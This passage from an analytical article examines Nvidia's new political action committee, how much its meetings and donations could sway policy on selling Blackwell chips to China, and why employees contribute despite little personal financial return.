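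The lawmakers Nvidia most needs to reach may be the least willing to take its PAC's money. Democrats are already using Trump's intervention for Huang in their campaign message for 2028, and Coons has promised to investigate the administration's relationship with "AI billionaires". A Democrat who accepted $5,000 from NVPAC would give her opponent material for an attack advertisement.

Any extra meetings that NVPAC gets for Nvidia are unlikely to change votes on whether China may buy Blackwell chips, because senators have taken public positions, voters and journalists are watching, and Anthropic and other opponents of the sales are lobbying too. The meetings might matter more for details that few people follow, such as how often a foreign data centre must report the location of its chips. An aide may have heard from nobody else on that point, and Nvidia's engineers know more about it than most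 people in Congress.

Nvidia could gain from NVPAC even if the committee's influence were too small for any study to detect. A one-in-10,000 increase in the chance of regaining one year of Chinese sales at their earlier level of $17.1 billion would be worth about $1.7 million in expected revenue. That is more than four times what the committee is likely to raise in a year, and Nvidia pays only its running costs. Nvidia's decision to form a PAC is therefore weak evidence that PACs have much influence.

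Employees who fund the committee have little financial reason to give, even if its contributions benefit Nvidia. Suppose an engineer owns $1 million of Nvidia shares and gives NVPAC $520, and the committee's contributions together raise the company's value by 0.3%. Her shares gain $3,000, but she gave only 1/750 of the committee's money, so her own gift accounts for about $4 of that gain. Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch argue that even a chief executive would not gain enough to justify contributing to a corporate PAC for the financial return alone. Employees who give must have other reasons, such as agreeing with Nvidia about policy, enjoying politics or wanting to please a manager.
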